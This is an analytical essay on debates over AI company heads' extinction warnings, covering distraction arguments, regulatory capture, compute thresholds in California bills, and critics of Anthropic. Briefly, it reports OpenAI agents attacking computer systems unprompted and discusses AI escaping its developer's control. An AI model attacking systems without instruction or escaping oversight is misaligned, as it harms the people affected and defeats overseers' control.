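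The one fall in the table comes very close to passing it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Perhaps misinformation seems less serious when compared with human extinction. But the third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the fall, so the result may well have been due to chance. People in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

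This is good evidence against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because participants could rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, whereas editors have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from hearing three years of speeches and interviews, and the experiments varied the subject of the headlines without testing whether it mattered who gave the warning. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

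Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction messages have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about job losses and damage to relationships and mental health. If so, this is another problem for the distraction claim, because extinction is not an especially good subject for drawing the public away from present harms.

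### What newspapers covered

Newspapers have to choose which AI risks to cover, and the best count of their choices is in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI. About half (50.6%) dealt with risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% with legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%. An article could count in more than one category.

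Extinction therefore took up a small part of the coverage, even in a period that included the 2023 statement. Environmental risks received less, at 1.86%, which supports Marx's view that they deserve more notice. But attention to extinction is unlikely to have caused that neglect, since economic risks alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles.

Allaham and colleagues counted articles, so a front-page story about extinction had the same weight as a short item on privacy. They did not measure whether reports of present harms became rarer when extinction was in the news, and their sample ends almost two years before the warnings of September 2026. They used an AI model to sort the articles and dropped the categories it sorted poorly, including structure and power, the category closest to Whittaker's complaint about who controls AI.

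Ryazanov and colleagues noticed that coverage after ChatGPT's release more often mentioned "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining them. Readers of such stories do not learn who might be hurt or which company would be responsible. This vagueness may serve the companies better than stories about extinction do, and counting topics would not reveal it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues state the distraction claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues examine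 whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone, and they conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

Swoboda and colleagues write that investment did grow, but that there is no evidence fear caused the growth, and that more money could also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, they write, but so were executives in other industries, who usually minimised risks. They also found little sign that companies frame the discussion around the future. As an example, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

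On politicians, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They add that Google search data showed interest in AI ethics growing or holding steady, and that organisations working on it were still receiving money.

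They reject the second premise because one cause can gain attention without another losing any. A person who starts to worry about extinction may look harder at AI in general. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data may help against discrimination but be useless against a machine that escapes control, so a laboratory with one team might have to choose which problem to work on.

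Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has its own reasons to reject the argument. The analysis is careful but asks critics to prove more than they need to. Lennard's complaint holds if executives find talk of extinction convenient, even if that talk did not make them prominent. Its conclusion about company framing also rests on evidence from before 2025. After September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their fears to the Security Council, it is harder to say that companies do not steer the discussion towards future risks.

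The policy examples have a different weakness. They show that politicians continued to act on present harms, but not how much more they might have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A fair test would compare budgets, staff and hearing time before and after the warnings, while allowing for the effect of ChatGPT itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

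## The view that the warnings seek rules that favour large firms

Some critics think company heads warn of extinction because they want regulation. These critics expect rules for a frightening technology to be expensive to follow, and the largest firms can best afford that expense. If that is the motive, a warning of extinction helps protect the speaker's company from competitors, and listeners should give it less weight as evidence of danger. Critics who call the warnings a distraction have nearly the opposite concern, that the warnings keep regulators away from AI companies.

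### Why a firm might want regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the standard theory behind this suspicion in 1971. He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" it covers, and that it works mainly to that industry's advantage (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Quote of the Day*, 2018). He allowed that a government might also force regulation on an industry.

Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms buy from politicians. The state can offer firms subsidies, control over who enters the market, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer control over entry to subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. In return, firms provide campaign money, jobs and votes. The public pays higher prices, but each voter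 loses so little that few bother to find out.

American airlines are a favourite example of regulatory capture. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines, then called trunk carriers, in 40 years. But the government deregulated the airlines in the late 1970s, which was hard to reconcile with Stigler's theory.

Stigler also studied licences for occupations such as lawyers, dentists, beauticians and embalmers. Licensing limits who can compete, so he expected the politically strongest occupations to obtain it first. Larger occupations did tend to get it earlier, though he called the results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states might equally have begun with the trades that served the most customers, where the public most needed protection. Stigler assumed that the industry's interests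 conflicted with the public's, but his data could not show that they did.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added the part of the theory that critics of AI companies use most. In 1976 he took a government job reviewing proposed regulations, and met industry representatives who were afraid he might get rid of costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, explains this using the laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. The bootleggers can profit without conspiring with the Baptists, whose moral argument gives politicians a respectable reason to pass the law.

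### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the extinction statement (Andreessen, 2023). He set the story during Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol altogether. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually won. A month later, he said in a podcast interview that big companies wanted a market in which nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers" and policy staff (Fortune, 2023).

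This version explains how Altman could sign the same statement as Hinton without sharing his motives. It is less useful for telling sincere believers from people who stand to profit. Andreessen counts some of the people building AI among the Baptists, and suggests they confess guilt to claim credit for the importance of their work. He also says that anyone who receives a salary or grant for raising the alarm is probably a bootlegger. By that test, an investor in start-ups who campaigns against regulation would also be a bootlegger.

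His historical evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but that the banks took over the reform and are now much larger. Their growth is poor evidence by itself, since they could have grown for other reasons, and a larger bank may still be safer if it has to hold more capital.

Andreessen concedes that bootleggers can use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. The capture argument therefore cannot show that AI is safe, so he argues separately that AI, like a toaster, will never come alive or have goals. That comparison has become less convincing since the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being told to. But his argument about who profits from regulation could still be correct.

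### Open-source developers and David Sacks

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who doubted the extinction risk, were mainly worried about harm to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, alter and run. In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were stirring up fear of extinction, and that lobbyists were using this fear to argue for damaging laws. In a post on X the same month, LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He told scientists who shared their fears that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition, and predicted that a few companies would come to control AI.

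Those who hold this view also argue that some rules would burden developers of open models, whatever their size. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off, but a developer who has published a model cannot recall the copies. A law that made developers answer for every later use, or keep the power to shut down every copy, would therefore be nearly impossible for an open developer to obey. Exempting small firms would not fully solve the problem, because many of them build on open models that a large company has paid to train.

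David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, made this argument while in government. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", as The Decoder reported, and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

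Sacks has objected to milder measures too. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that he had warned Trump against voluntary testing of new models, because it would act as a licence in practice and a later administration could make it compulsory. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences in the US. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks predicted models would wait in long queues for approval while China's would not.

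When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and wrote that product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful goods, already disciplined them.

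The cartel objection is probably his strongest. Competition law exists partly to stop leading firms from agreeing to hold back supply. An agreement to slow down among only the leading firms would cost them money, because their rivals would catch up. But a law that makes everybody slow down together may let the leaders keep their lead for longer and spend less to defend it. Company heads have usually asked for such a law. Somebody who truly feared the technology would want it too, because a slowdown that rivals can ignore does little for safety.

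All of these critics have a stake in the debate. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in start-ups and says it built a political programme to defend them. LeCun's employer gave its models away, and Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies. Sacks remained a partner in Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, and had obtained ethics waivers over his financial interests while in office, according to *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to him, notes that he went on to co-chair a presidential science council whose members include Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg.

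Accusations of regulatory capture can benefit an industry. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) doubt the sincerity of some people who make the accusation about AI, including Andreessen, LeCun and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue. They also cite a study of Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating the taxi trade. But Ng's or Sacks's investments do not make the argument wrong, and much of it rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

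### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer, whatever its size, $10 million a year in tests, audits and legal advice. That is 0.2% of spending for a company with an annual budget of $5 billion, but 20% for one with a budget of $50 million. The large company might reasonably support the law if having a few small rivals drop out were worth more than $10 million a year to it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes it as a way for established firms to gain pricing power or market share.

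A licence adds delay. A start-up with $50 million that spends $4 million a month would use up $24 million, nearly half its money, during a six-month wait for approval, before it had sold anything. An established company can keep selling last year's model while it waits. Officials also have to judge whether each applicant is safe enough, and large firms have the resources to get to know those officials. Sacks is right about these drawbacks of licensing, even if he exaggerates how many of the proposals amount to a licence.

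Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, however, would have applied only above a threshold, and the two best-known Californian bills also had thresholds. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered adaptations of those models that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down, but the shutdown requirement applied only to copies they controlled, which partly addressed the open-source objection.

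SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it sets no minimum training cost. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of these models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. Neither text required developers to get a licence from the state before releasing a model.

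The effect is easier to see with a third firm in the example, a challenger with a $400 million budget and $200 million in revenue. It has spent $150 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The start-up has trained nothing near that size, and the giant earns well over $500 million. In this example, the full duties cost $10 million a year and SB 53's lighter ones cost $1 million. Only the thresholds come from the bills, and the other figures are invented.

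| Firm | Annual budget | No threshold | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Challenger | $400 million | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Both thresholds exempt the start-up completely. Under SB 1047 the challenger, the firm most likely to threaten the giant's position, would still carry more than twelve times the giant's burden relative to its budget. SB 53 almost removes the difference. Even in the worst case, 2.5% is small next to what the challenger spends on computing power, and that cost does far more than either bill to keep new firms from competing to build the largest models.

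A compute threshold can go out of date, though. As chips get cheaper, more firms can afford 10²⁶ operations, and a threshold that once covered only the largest firms starts to cover their smaller competitors. Sacks made this argument in October 2026 about a draft bill from Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". SB 1047 paired 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million. At that rate, 10²⁵ would cost about $10 million, and the start-up with $50 million could cross the threshold. His point is fair for any threshold based on computing power alone, but a minimum revenue like the one in SB 53 is a simple remedy.

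### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues studied what AI companies want from American policymakers and how they try to get it. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and the others were with academics, researchers, think-tank staff, advocates and funders, including four in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

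The team defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways companies might exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Ten mentioned influence over academics, for instance through research funding, and nine mentioned companies' control of information about their own models. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the status of executives. One interviewee described politicians who wanted to be seen "with the cool tech CEO".

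A company head's warning of extinction could work through several of these channels at once. It directs lawmakers' attention to a particular danger, comes from someone with high status, and draws on knowledge that lawmakers cannot easily check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture for similar reasons, since officials who know they lack expertise seek advice from the companies that have it.

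But most of Wei's interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none, the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks describe. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those said that barriers to entry did not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $10 million compliance cost would be 1% of a billion-dollar run. Another thought AI companies had no reason yet to want protection, because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, as Kahn noted.

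A former congressional staffer suggested a subtler version of the charge, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. SB 53 partly fits, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for managing severe risks before the law required them. But because of the law's revenue threshold, the competitors it forces to catch up are mostly large firms too.

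The study cannot show how often any of this happens or whether it changes the law. The team did not choose the interviewees at random, and the list Wei showed them may have prompted some answers. Experts can also be wrong about private meetings they did not attend. Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and the interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The interviews are good evidence of the channels that informed observers were watching in early 2024, but weak evidence about the motives of Altman or Amodei.

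### Whether a rule can help a large firm and still be right

In August 2026, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post responding to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tried very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and that many of the rules it had favoured exempted firms with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. This is a good answer for start-ups, but less reassuring for a challenger that has just outgrown the exemptions. It also does little for an open developer with a very large model, though Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for such models.

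Defenders of the company heads also note that academics with no AI company to protect have asked for similar or stricter rules. Bengio called for licensing at the Security Council after Altman had stopped calling for it, and Russell wanted regulators to be able to take dangerous systems off the market. Their support shows that there are reasons for the proposals besides profit, so critics have to answer those reasons as well as expose the motive. It does not refute the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which predicts that sincere people will support the same law as the people who profit from it.

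Russell likes to say that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to obey more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn accepts that restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would give up the rules to help the smaller ones. The comparison has limits, because opening a restaurant doesn't cost a billion dollars, and losing a competitor matters more in a market with only five or six serious ones. Kahn is still right that a rule's benefit to large firms is a drawback to weigh against its safety benefits, and that it can't settle the matter by itself.

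The danger of capture may also be a reason to design rules differently. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because it could be captured by AI companies or by industries that AI threatens, such as law, education and health care. Sacks would rely on lawsuits, which do not require a firm to ask permission first, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and nobody could bring one after an extinction. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares the worry about capture but concludes that the government should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

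### What capture would look like

If the warnings were meant to keep out competitors, the resulting rules should favour established firms. They would require newcomers to get permission while letting established firms keep the models they already sold. Compliance would cost a small firm about as much as a large one. The required tests would match the established firms' existing methods, whether or not those methods improved safety. After some years, regulators would have approved hardly any new developers, as happened with the airlines.

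No American law favouring large AI firms in this way had appeared by late 2026. Congress had not created a licence for AI models, and California's law puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers. This is evidence against the claim that company heads have won protection from competition by frightening people, but some of them may still want it.

The evidence is better for the kind of capture that worried Wei's interviewees, in which companies obtain rules too weak to restrain them. It comes from the Anthropic draft that Sacks attacked, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have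 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws, and AI companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Anthropic had already told Politico that the draft followed proposals it had been making to lawmakers since June. After safety advocates protested, it said it would revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

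Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, and Hashim thought it restrained the leading ones too little. Both could be right, and a law with both faults would suit a large AI company very well. Exempting companies below a minimum revenue would answer Sacks's objection without burdening Anthropic much. Making it easier to block a model would answer Hashim's, but it would burden Anthropic considerably.

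## The view that the risk is real but company heads should not speak for it

Andreessen and Sacks attack the company heads partly because they think the danger is exaggerated. Many people who fear extinction are just as critical of the company heads. They accept most of what Altman and Amodei say about the danger but object to those two men being the ones to say it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

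### Warning and building at once

Critics fear that when a company head says AI might kill everyone and then announces a better model, the public may conclude that he doesn't believe his own warning. Or people may conclude that he believes it and thinks the risk is worth taking, so it can't be very bad. Onlookers might draw the same conclusions about an engineer who warns that a bridge may collapse and then drives across it every morning. Proof that the company head is sincere would rule out only the first conclusion.

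The tone of the warnings may add to the problem. The Warning Shots podcast episode *Anthropic's “Safe AI” Narrative Is Falling Apart* suggests that the calm, reassuring manner of an essay by Amodei might be more dangerous than open alarm, because it makes the public feel less urgency.

These critics also worry that people who first hear of extinction risk from Anthropic may judge the idea by their opinion of the company. If Anthropic then breaks a promise or makes a fortune, those people may dismiss both the company and the danger, although neither event would show whether advanced AI can escape control. This is a guess about how people reason, and the critics offer no experiment to support it.

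Company heads reply that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway, and less carefully. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has a greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it.

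Soares thinks Amodei has failed in this duty. He cites a television appearance in September 2026, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. An independent scientist would have had no employer to defend and could simply have answered the question.

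### Employees who asked for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and noted that the companies had acknowledged these risks. But the companies held most of the evidence about their own systems, had only weak obligations to share it with governments, and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories argued that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept many of them quiet.

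They asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding money that an employee has already earned.
2. Employees would have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.
3. The company would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
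4. It would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks in question. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and said its staff already had an anonymous hotline. The month before, after public criticism, it had told former employees that it would release them from promises not to disparage the company.

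Six of the letter's thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Altman had warned of extinction under his own name a year earlier, but some of his staff evidently did not feel free to do the same. The letter disclosed no model secrets, so it added little to the evidence of danger. But it weakens the idea that a company head can pass on his staff's fears, since his company may have the power to stop them from correcting him.

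### A demand that the company heads did not sign

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The statement called for a ban on developing it until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

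More than 800 people had signed by the time it appeared. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had also signed the 2023 statement, and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter but not the 2023 statement. The new signatories included people from well outside technology, such as Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

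The company heads signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one. Both are short, at 22 and 30 words, but the second asked for a ban on superintelligence, which would have stopped them from doing what they were trying to do. Their absence does not prove that their earlier signatures were insincere, because a person can fear superintelligence and still think a ban unworkable. But comparing the two lists does separate people who would only say that AI threatens human survival from people who would also ask governments to forbid superintelligence.

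### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he said in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

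Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press but told colleagues privately that they were afraid. This is nearly the opposite of the accusation that company heads exaggerate the danger to sell their products. If he was right, these executives and researchers had been softening their public warnings, and their jobs gave them reasons to do so.

Coxon's account of private conversations is hearsay, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported much of what he said. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger later clarified that he considered current models low risk and was worried about future AI that could repeatedly improve itself. His forecast also covered a longer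 period than Coxon's (The Rundown AI, *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*).

Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The two men agreed almost entirely on the facts about the danger, but they disagreed about whether a careful company at the front of the race makes a catastrophe less likely. That is also a question of fact, so the technology blogger paddo (2026) went too far in concluding, in *I Agree With Jacob*, that the disagreement had never been about the facts.

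By paddo's count, the posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the posts in which Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, explained his resignation in 2024. A 27-year-old little known outside the industry had reached an audience comparable to a company head's, although views don't measure the number of people reached, and many who saw the posts may have scrolled past them. In the days that followed, the British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

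Five days after the resignation, Coxon appeared on the ABC programme *This Week*. The network's *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (ABC News, 2026) described him as a former safety researcher, but his work had been to make models more capable. He was well placed to know how fast they were improving and how his colleagues talked about it. Viewers would have assumed that he specialised in testing whether models were safe, but he had less direct experience of that.

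### Bengio's appeal to the staff

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the research he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He asked employees of these companies to consider whether they were doing the same.

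In his speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio complained that the companies had no convincing technical solution to offer. He later noted that Altman and Amodei had given the Council speeches "very similar to mine". If Bengio and Altman can give almost the same speech, an audience can learn very little about either of them from it. Bengio quoted Altman's line that "we have a choice in front of us", and replied that what the company heads did was "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice".

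He accepted that shareholders, profit and the race put real pressure on the company heads. But he rejected the arguments that America must build self-improving AI before China, and that one company must build it before the others because only that company can be trusted. He thought no country or company was ready to build such AI safely, so it made no difference who did so first.

The appeal has a weakness that Bengio partly acknowledged. Employees, he wrote, have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. If the most worried leave, those who stay will be less worried on average, and the company head will hear fewer objections from people he has to listen to. Bengio answered that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough to justify staying.

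Bengio was also recruiting for a project of his own. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio says it is not in the race for self-improving AI. But he too now warns about AI while building it, so a sceptic could fairly ask him some of the questions he puts to Altman.

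### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing its rivals to build AI that improves itself, despite the company's own warnings that such AI might escape human control and give too much power to too few people. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

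*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three more detailed charges that CAIS made against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. The second is that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules for increasingly capable models. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Because these charges are about conduct, outsiders can check them far more easily than a forecast of extinction.

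The organisers acknowledged on the statement's website that Anthropic's rivals were racing too. They had singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and used that reputation for commercial and political ends. They were therefore objecting to the company's claim to speak for safety as much as to anything it had built. But other company heads might conclude from this criticism that it is safer to keep quiet, because a company that builds the same systems and never mentions extinction would escape the charge of hypocrisy.

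The signatories would agree on very little else. They include Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the leaders of PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon also signed. Under the name Beff Jezos, he founded e/acc, a movement whose members want AI built as fast as possible. The organisers also recruited Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics; and Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the movement from which AI safety grew. The Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics signed too. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

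A signatory did not have to believe that AI threatens humanity, because the statement attributes that warning to Anthropic. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, had argued for years that fears of an AI takeover were overblown, and he could sign without changing his mind. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is also ambiguous. Someone who agrees with Sacks can take it to mean rules that hurt start-ups, while someone who agrees with Hashim can take it to mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. The list of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic had spread across the AI debate, but weak evidence of how many of them fear extinction.

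Some of the signatories also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was running a newer AI firm. Verdon heads a hardware company, and Wolf's business relies on open models, which some safety rules would burden. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, has advised xAI. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount these signatures a little, though that reason doesn't apply to most of the professors.

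### How CAIS changed allies

In 2023 CAIS listed Amodei fifth among the signatories of the extinction-risk statement, but three and a half years later it was campaigning against his company.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) at first understated its role in the statement. Its announcement on the day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing. But its newsletter six days later says that CAIS led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. Signs of the break had appeared earlier in 2026, when CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

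CAIS kept the support of Laurence Tribe, Bill McKibben, Tegmark and David Krueger, who all signed both statements. Krueger had suggested the one-sentence format in 2023. But Hinton, Bengio and Russell are not among the ninety or so people named on the website. They had lent the 2023 statement much of its scientific authority, and all three have criticised the race between companies. They may have disliked singling out one company, or it may only be that nobody asked them.

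Hendrycks said that people in the new coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognised the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is for the greater good. Such an alliance is useful for denying that Anthropic speaks for AI safety, but it would be a poor spokesman for AI safety because its members could not agree on whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

### The case for speakers inside the companies

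Anthropic's defence predates the November statement. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by proving that a careful company could succeed commercially, which would give others a reason to compete on safety. Amodei had made the same case at length in October, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that the race to the top worked far better when the company pursuing it was at the frontier. He said that Anthropic had made very costly safety decisions in the previous year and that these far outweighed the failings on Calvin's list, though he agreed that some of those failings were mistakes.

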